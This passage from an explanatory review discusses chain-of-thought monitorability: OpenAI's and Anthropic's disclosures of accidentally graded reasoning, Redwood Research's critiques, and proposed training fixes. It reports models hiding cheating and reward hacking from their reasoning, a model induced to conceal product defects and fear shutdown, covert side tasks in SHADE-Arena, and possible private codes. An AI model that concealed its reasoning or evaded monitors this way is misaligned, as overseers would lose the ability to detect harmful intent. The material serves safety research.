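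Laboratories that want to use reasoning as evidence therefore let monitors read it but try to keep it from the graders that set the reward. OpenAI's president, Brockman (2026), shared the company's statement of this rule on X: "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL" (reinforcement learning). In a July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that readable reasoning offers an imperfect but valuable chance to catch bad intentions, that training could easily destroy this chance, and that developers should weigh this when they decide how to train.

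A drawback of this rule is that the grader cannot mark down response B for its two miscounts, because the grader never receives the reasoning. The rubric and ranking methods for multimodal models are designed to give the judge the reasoning.

The rule is also easy to break by mistake. Developers train on a large mixture of environments, each with its own tasks and reward code. If one environment passes the whole transcript to its grader instead of only the final answer, the reasoning also affects the reward. The model still learns its tasks, so nothing visibly goes wrong. In spring 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that this had happened to models they had already deployed.

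### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded a limited amount of reasoning while training models that it released. In parts of the training, the language models that scored transcripts were also given the chains of thought, and their scores contributed to the reward. OpenAI found the error by checking its past training runs with an automated system built to detect when chains of thought are used to compute the reward.

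A community news post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. The affected samples were a fairly small part of each model's training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (full records of individual attempts at a task).

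That figure comes from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), the most detailed outside assessment. Redwood is a non-profit that works on risks from misaligned AI. OpenAI gave Redwood staff an early draft of the analysis, then added answers to their most important questions. The reviewer had no access to the models or the training data, and it remained unclear whether the 1.5% refers to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

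OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Part of its evidence came from comparing the grader that received the reasoning with a version that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. In this test, then, access to the reasoning affected the scores no more than a small change in the prompt's wording did. If a grader gives much the same scores with and without the reasoning, training puts little pressure on the model to change its reasoning.

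OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI reran the training, presumably with the error removed, and the score came out the same. The rerun is the better comparison, because within a single run the accidental grading could have lowered monitorability while the rest of training raised it, leaving the score flat. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

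OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change the reasoning. It applied various amounts of reinforcement learning in which the reward depended on the reasoning, then checked several properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. None of the amounts tested was enough to change these properties. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

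### How a small effect could go unnoticed

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had seemed quite possible beforehand. But the reviewer points out that both measurements could still have missed a serious effect.

Suppose the model's reasoning includes a remark about wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the trajectories scored by the affected grader, and the grader lowers the score only in those trajectories. During training, the model learns to omit such remarks, and its reasoning otherwise stays the same. The monitorability score would not change, since it depends on other things.

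The comparison of graders would not detect this either. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of trajectories, so access to the reasoning could change a further 1% of verdicts without standing out. Comparing more trajectories would not help much, because the 3% depends on how much the two prompts differ. As a better measure, the reviewer suggests averaging the scores over several prompts, with and without the reasoning, and dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would estimate how much of the reward the reasoning explains. An average could still hide the example above, in which the grader reacts strongly but very rarely.

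Whether such a rare reaction could change a model depends on the amount of training. OpenAI has not published that figure, which is commercially sensitive, but the reviewer guesses that the whole run may have used about ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the affected grader scored trajectories containing 150 billion tokens, and if the reasoning changed the score in 1% of them, the changed scores covered 1.5 billion tokens. That would be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than almost any published research has used to study how quickly training damages monitorability.

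The review multiplies 1.5% by the example's 0.1% and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the product is 1.5 in 100,000. The review's figure would be right if the grader's verdict changed 1% of the time. At 0.1%, the total is 150 million tokens. If a trajectory averages 10,000 tokens, that is about 15,000 trajectories in which the model lost reward for mentioning its goal, not 150,000.

The smaller number does not rule this out. Training with ACRE's consistency reward on only 9,200 questions clearly changed how a model's reasoning related to its answers, though that model was much smaller and the reward acted on something present in every response. Training has fewer chances to act on a rare remark, and fewer still as the remark becomes rarer, so the last traces would disappear slowly.

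The reviewer also considers a grader that nearly always ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. To estimate the effect of such weak pressure, the reviewer assumes that weakening a signal has the same effect as applying it to proportionally fewer trajectories. A signal that accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward would then change the reasoning about as much as a full-strength signal on one ten-thousandth as many trajectories. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but presents it as an estimate.

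Under GRPO, a small average effect on reward can still put strong pressure on a model. Whenever the other rewards are tied, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small deduction as much force as a large one, as with the padded response that a rubric judge overrated. OpenAI has not disclosed how it normalises rewards, so this may not apply to its models.

OpenAI's experiments address the question of scale, and the reviewer finds them compelling for the properties they tested. But different properties may change at different speeds. Most of the affected samples probably include some indication of how confident the model is, so a run with a million samples gives hundreds of thousands of chances to reward confidence. A remark that occurs once in a thousand samples comes up only a thousand times in the same run. Using as many affected samples as the released models had therefore does not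 reproduce the pressure on rare remarks. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare properties.

In the reviewer's personal judgement, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the error would otherwise have raised, and there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other alarming things. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the 0.1% example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts, or had models read enough, to know that such remarks did not occur.

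Even in the bad case, monitoring might suffer less than one would expect. The reviewer thinks that a model trained out of mentioning its goals would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out. But developers would lose the early evidence of those goals. They would then have a misleading picture of the model's alignment, and later models trained partly on its outputs could inherit the problem.

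How convincing OpenAI's case is depends on how much the reader trusts the company, because several claims rest on information that OpenAI did not share. The reviewer finds the analysis very reasonable if that information is favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI selected the evidence to reassure people.

The reviewer also warns against focusing only on accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor, and rewarding the final output can also affect the reasoning. Either of these may matter more than the 1.5%.

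### The errors in training Claude

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure a month before OpenAI, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). The report assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily itself and released only to selected customers. Anthropic writes that it does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters that could read the reasoning had selected some of the older models' transcripts that Mythos Preview learned to imitate, and a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in some training environments.

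The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, Anthropic's word for trajectories. These episodes came from office tasks, a small set of STEM environments, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Models commonly operate graphical interfaces from screenshots, so the error probably also affected some multimodal training.

The 8% figure covers episodes in which the reward code had access to the reasoning, but the reasoning may not have affected the reward in all of them. For example, a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward regardless of the reasoning. In some cases, however, the reasoning went to preference models, which are trained to score what people prefer, and it could easily have affected their scores.

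The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review of the OpenAI case gives a figure of 8% for Mythos Preview and both of these models, but Anthropic's April document gives that figure only for Mythos Preview.

There had been at least two earlier cases, which Redwood Research collected in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). In one, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. Anthropic (2025) described this case in a pilot risk report.

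In December 2025, between the Opus 4 case and the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic evidently intended to avoid such training by then, but the April disclosure shows that a stated practice could fail over several models without anyone noticing.

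### Did the error change Claude's reasoning?

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Two of its tests are relevant to this question. In one, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems as well as before. This is good evidence that the model does not hide information in the exact wording of its reasoning. But a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out, so the test cannot detect omissions.

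The other test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a secret side task alongside its main task and measures how often it completes both without the monitor noticing. In transcripts with long chains of thought, previous models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. On a second, unpublished test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

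If graded reasoning had taught the model to leave things out, the rise on SHADE-Arena would be expected. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than earlier models, which could produce the same rise. Telling the two explanations apart would require a run like OpenAI's repetition of GPT-5.4 Instant, and Anthropic's document describes none.

Anthropic relied little on the reasoning in any case. Citing studies of omitted hints, it wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Its narrower claim was that if a topic does not appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably has not worked through it step by step, because each step has to go through the text. That leaves only the computation behind a single token, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be. Mythos Preview can handle much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning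 than without it, which supports the claim. The model does get a small benefit from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so it does some computation that the text doesn't reflect, but Anthropic considers that kind much weaker.

This argument would still hold if the accidental grading did some damage. Redwood Research thinks that training against the reasoning mostly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and hardly improves its ability to think without writing. A plan too complex to form without writing would still appear in the text, but a simple preference or a suspicion of being tested might not. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the text than OpenAI's, but he doesn't consider the accidents the main cause. He suspects that Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its output,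 so training on the output shapes both.

Anthropic's April document also describes an indirect influence. Early in training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models. Those models had imitated still earlier ones, the oldest of which had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### What changed after the disclosures

In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates in its Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes the shares of episodes that leaked reasoning into the reward and that Anthropic then trained on. These shares are lower bounds. The last column below, calculated from them, gives the probability that 100 randomly drawn episodes would include at least one leak.

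| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning (%) | Chance of a leak among 100 episodes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 | over 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7 | 94 |

The 5.1% for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%. The difference may arise because the new figure is a lower bound and covers only episodes that Anthropic trained on, but the quoted passage contains no explanation of it. Anthropic also admitted that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Mowshowitz concludes that readers should doubt any claim that the problem is now fixed.

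He says Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, as the SHADE-Arena result suggests, though it sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. This view is firmer than the one Anthropic held in April and less reassuring than OpenAI's conclusion about its own models. The larger share at Anthropic, 5.1% compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, may partly explain the difference. But the two companies used different tests on different models, so the comparison doesn't establish a safe level of exposure.

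Redwood Research argued in its post on the Claude cases that Anthropic could have found the error with little work. Someone reading the exact inputs to the reward function for 100 random episodes would probably have caught an error that affected 8% of them. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a check for later models would take one person a couple of weeks.

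The August figures suggest that was optimistic for Opus 4.6. If leaks occurred in 0.2% of its episodes, a sample of 100 would have missed them about four times in five. To have a 95% chance of detecting a leak that affects 0.1% of episodes, the sample would need to be about 3,000. Since the errors occurred in particular environments, checking a few episodes from every environment would be more efficient than sampling from the whole mixture.

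Redwood Research also describes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes random finished trajectories, changes only the reasoning and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must have had access to the reasoning. Hint tests apply the same kind of intervention to the model instead of the reward. The program could check many more trajectories than people can read, but it would miss a grader that reacts to only one remark in a thousand unless the changed reasoning happened to contain such a remark.

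The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. Within weeks, OpenAI found through its own scan that it had not done so. Outsiders could not see the error in the models' behaviour, and OpenAI noticed it only after building a system to look for it. According to the community post, that system now scans the company's reinforcement learning runs for leaks.

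## The mutual-information objective: rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the model's incentive to write what they like. But a monitor may still learn little from the reasoning, because training on answers alone also changes how a model reasons. In Anthropic's hint experiment, for example, the model admitted to using the hints more often early in training, but the rate then levelled off.

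### Monitorability under ordinary training

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how much this depends on the training data. They used GRPO, with rewards for accuracy and format only, to train two small text models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Separate copies were trained on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or a mixture. They then planted hints in test questions and used a language model as a monitor, which read the reasoning for signs that the hints had influenced the response. The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags by the share of other responses that it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

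| Training data | Best gain in score, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures come from the best checkpoint in each phase, so chance variation inflates them somewhat. The averages also obscure some losses; for example, science training made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. Instruction-following data helped even when it was added late. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and 600 more on instruction following, Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version trained without instruction-following data.

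Monitorability did not reliably improve with accuracy. Xiong and colleagues link the monitorability gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt will probably mention a hint in it more often. This helps the monitor, but it doesn't mean that the reasoning produced the answer.

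The rewards in that study measured what they were supposed to measure. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied the effect of faulty rewards. They trained three open models on three tasks, each time training one version with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward. Both rewards depended only on the output.

- The prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward paid for exceeding it.
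- The model scored a Gemini response against a Claude response that people had rated equal, and the faulty reward favoured Gemini.
- The model wrote code, and the faulty reward paid for passing some of the tests but not all.

The models trained on the faulty reward showed the behavior it rewarded in at least 93% of responses on the first two tasks and 59% on coding. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these responses on average. On the first task, some outputs were three times over the limit while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

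The second task resembles the training of the multimodal judges described earlier, which also learn from verdicts alone. All three of those models had monitorability scores between 0.01 and 0.04, so judges trained on biased labels can evidently learn the bias but rarely mention it in their reasoning.

The study exaggerates the practical danger in some ways. A monitor that also saw the output could catch the overlong responses by counting words, and real training errors rarely contradict the prompt so directly. The coding scores also varied widely between runs. But the reasoning in these experiments left out what the models had learned to do, even though nobody had put any pressure on it.

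Yan and Hewitt's remedy relies on the models' tendency to discuss whatever the prompt mentions. They gave a language model examples of responses that earned high and low rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward and put it in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. On the judging task, one model's reasoning stated a preference for the response labelled as Gemini's.

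OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies model development from pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) to reinforcement learning. It uses two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that needs to write less can reveal less. The second, controllability, is how well the model follows instructions about its reasoning, such as reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Better text prediction after pretraining and some changes in architecture improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to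 monitor through their reasoning.

Eight months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had been more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, controllability in that study ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. Two earlier OpenAI models did much worse, with GPT-5.5 Thinking at 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 16.1%. Reinforcement learning's effect on controllability therefore seems to depend on the details of the training, as its effect on monitorability did for Xiong and colleagues.

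A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November study, the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor in some tests.

Rewards on outputs can also affect the reasoning. Drori and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too, and that training directly reinforces such reasoning if it makes safe outputs more likely.

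### Rewarding reasoning that narrows down the output

If unrewarded reasoning can become uninformative, developers could reward it for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by rewarding mutual information, here the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

Suppose a model answers the cup question "1" half of the time and "2" the other half. Before reading the reasoning, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about the answer, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning always includes a subtraction and the answer always matches its result, reading it removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning is always "Let me look at the cups carefully", reading it removes none, so the mutual information is zero. If the answer matches the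 subtraction nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

To turn this into a reward, the model writes a group of *n* responses to each prompt, as GRPO already requires. For each response, the training program computes how probable its output is after its own reasoning and after every other reasoning text in the group. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the probability of response *i*'s output after the reasoning of response *k*, and let $L_i$ be the length of that output in tokens. The reward for response *i* is

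$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{(p_{i,1} + p_{i,2} + \dots + p_{i,n})/n}$$

The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the group's reasoning on average.

The table uses invented probabilities to apply this to five responses to the photograph, including a new one, H, whose reasoning is vague. After reasoning with a subtraction, the model gives a 90% chance to the answer the subtraction leads to and 10% to the other. After H's reasoning, both answers are equally likely.

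| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Probability after own reasoning | Group average | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Three red, two blue; 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 | +0.65 |
| B | Four red, three blue; 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 | +0.65 |
| D | Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 | +0.65 |
| E | Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | −1.93 |
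| H | Let me look at the cups carefully | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 |

The reward needs no labels because it doesn't compare answers with an answer key. A, B and D earn the same amount, even though B misreads the picture and D's answer is wrong. The reward also uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs no monitor and there is no separate grader for the model to exploit. GRPO-CARE's likelihood bonus also measures how strongly the reasoning supports the answer, but only for answers known to be correct.

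D and E have the same reasoning and very different rewards. This reward trains only the reasoning tokens, so the average over many samples matters. After that reasoning, the reward is +0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 one time in ten, or about +0.37 on average. This is the earlier 0.53 bits in natural-log units. The average reward for H's reasoning is zero.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the rewards at the group's 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the less informative reasoning. They also limit how far the model's outputs for a given piece of reasoning can drift from those of the model before this training.

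Without that limit, a model could develop a private code. It could write "What a nice picture" before every 1 and "What a lovely picture" before every 2, and earn the full reward while a human reader learned nothing. The limit penalizes this code because the original model would not have treated the two phrases so differently. The limit is not absolute, and it wouldn't prevent the model from using a code that the original model already had.

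### Results on degraded models

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative during earlier training. They had trained the first, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason briefly. GPT-5.6 Luna rated from 0 to 4 how completely and legibly the reasoning explained the output. The training for brevity had lowered the average rating on GPQA science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new objective recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 24% on AIME mathematics problems. Anwar and colleagues claim the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability, which fits the GPQA result but not the other two. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved.

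The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to cheat on short programming problems by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while its reasoning concealed this from a monitor. The "neither" column is the remainder after the first two columns, presumably programs that failed even the visible tests.

| Version | Cheating (%) | Correct (%) | Neither (%) | Cheating flagged by monitor (%) | Other programs flagged (%) |
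| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Mutual information only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| With the limit on outputs | 26.6 | 48.6 | 24.8 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, and correct programs became four times as common. But about 25% of the programs now seem to fail the visible tests, up from about 2.5% before. Without the limit, more than two thirds failed them, so the low rate of cheating in that case partly reflects a model that can no longer program well.

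For the third model, the researchers followed an earlier experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B read invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and to fear shutdown if a monitor noticed. The model denied defects in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and the monitor flagged 39.5% of these denials. After training with the full method, the model denied defects in 24.5% of relevant conversations, and the monitor flagged 93.1% of the denials.

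Here the version without the limit did better, with no denials. The limit keeps the outputs close to those of the model before repair, which behaved badly, so it can preserve misbehaviour as well as skill.

The method doesn't reward honesty as such. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways the method can improve monitorability. The model can reveal what it was already doing, or it can switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The reward doesn't favour either, and a model that openly planned to deceive a customer and then did so would score well. The customer-support model probably became more honest because honest reasoning was still easy for it to produce. The original GPT-OSS-120B had disclosed defects in 98.8% of such conversations.

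### Results on undegraded models

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had no induced problem. They cut off its reasoning at various points and asked monitors to predict, from the reasoning up to that point, whether the response would be safe once the model continued. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, for the same task. The last three columns give balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

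| Benchmark | Unsafe responses (%) | GPT-4.1 nano as monitor | Qwen3.5-35B as monitor | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 25.7 → 19.0 | 60.5 → 70.2 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1 → 22.4 | 64.1 → 67.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9 → 22.8 | 61.3 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

The gain is between 3 and 11 points everywhere, which is strong evidence that the effect is real, though a monitor at 70% still makes many mistakes. The probe still outperformed both text monitors, so some information about the upcoming response was easier to read from the activations than from the text.

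In another test, the researchers looked for passages of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten points. On GPQA, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's responses with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The reasoning also grew from 71 to 115 sentences, which gives such passages more chances to occur. On ethical questions with a cue favouring one answer, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's share rose from 24% to 32% while its reasoning more than doubled in length.

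The method's clearest drawback for undegraded models is longer reasoning, which takes more time and compute. The added length also makes the gains harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so some of the improvement might come from length alone. A control with equally long reasoning but no mutual-information reward would settle this. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that they created the failures deliberately, and that the gains may not carry over to natural failures in stronger models or survive further training.

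### Rewarding reasoning with a judge instead

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) decide in advance what the reasoning should reveal. They write pairs of prompts for the same task, one plain and one with an added influence, which could be extra evidence, a suggested answer, a request to answer wrongly, or an incentive to deceive. In one version of their method, language-model judges score the reasoning and the final answer separately, and their scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

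In the other two versions, a copy of the model with extra instructions acts as a teacher. It shows how to describe the influence, including when the model considers and rejects it, and the student learns to do the same without the instructions. All three versions generally improved monitorability on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, though the gains varied with the model and the monitor.

This way of measuring also corrects a weakness in hint tests. Suppose 60 of 100 responses choose the suggested answer with the hint and only 20 of 100 without it. The hint caused at least 40 of the 60, but nobody can tell which ones. If a monitor flags 30 of the 60, all 30 flags may fall on responses that the hint changed, or only 10 may, because up to 20 responses would have given the same answer anyway. The monitor's true detection rate is therefore between 25% and 75%. Earlier work used the upper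 figure. In one test, training raised a score based on the upper figure by 12.5 points and lowered a score based on the lower figure by 6.2 points.

The two approaches have different risks. A model trained on a judge's score may learn to mention the hint because judges like it, whether or not the hint mattered, and a judge that stays the same throughout training gives the model a fixed target to learn. Anwar and colleagues report that rewarding the judge's accuracy directly has also had limited and inconsistent results in earlier work. Training on four kinds of influence may not help with other kinds.

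The mutual-information reward avoids these problems, but as Fu and colleagues point out, it can reward details unrelated to the behaviour a monitor is looking for. For example, reasoning that drafts a reply word for word predicts the output extremely well but may omit the motive. In their earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract what the text contains.

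The mutual-information objective also rewards reasoning, so it departs from a strict reading of the practice of not applying rewards to the chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally breached. However, it doesn't penalise any particular thought.

### Is informative reasoning faithful?

The reward does measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which a judge cannot tell from the text alone. The two versions of response A have identical text, but one comes from a model that counts the cups and the other from a model that answers 1 out of habit. Swapping in reasoning that leads to 2 changes the counting model's answer, so its reasoning can earn a reward. The other model answers 1 whatever the reasoning, so the probabilities are all the same and the reward is zero.

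But the reward has no effect on the second model. If every response in the group earns zero, every advantage is also zero, and training doesn't change the habit. Similarly, if a hint makes a model choose C every time, the reasoning can't reduce uncertainty about the answer, because there is none, so a response that mentions the hint earns no more than one that omits it.

The output can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning leaves out what caused the answer. If a hint caused response D's miscount, as in Zaman and Srivastava's argument, D would still earn the full reward without mentioning the hint. A response that stated its answer at the start would also earn the full reward, and this is the easiest way to satisfy GRPO-CARE and ACRE too. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the new method made reasoning and output more consistent in all their settings. Anwar and colleagues treat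 monitorability as a weaker property than complete faithfulness.

The models in *Monitorability Is Trainable* are all text-only. The formula would work unchanged for a multimodal model, with the picture as part of the prompt, but the reward might be weak. When Zhao and colleagues made Video-R1 skip its reasoning, its accuracy on spatial questions hardly changed. If such a model gives nearly the same answer whatever its reasoning, it can get almost no reward. The formula also doesn't compare the reasoning with the picture, so a multimodal version would still need a separate check that the two match.
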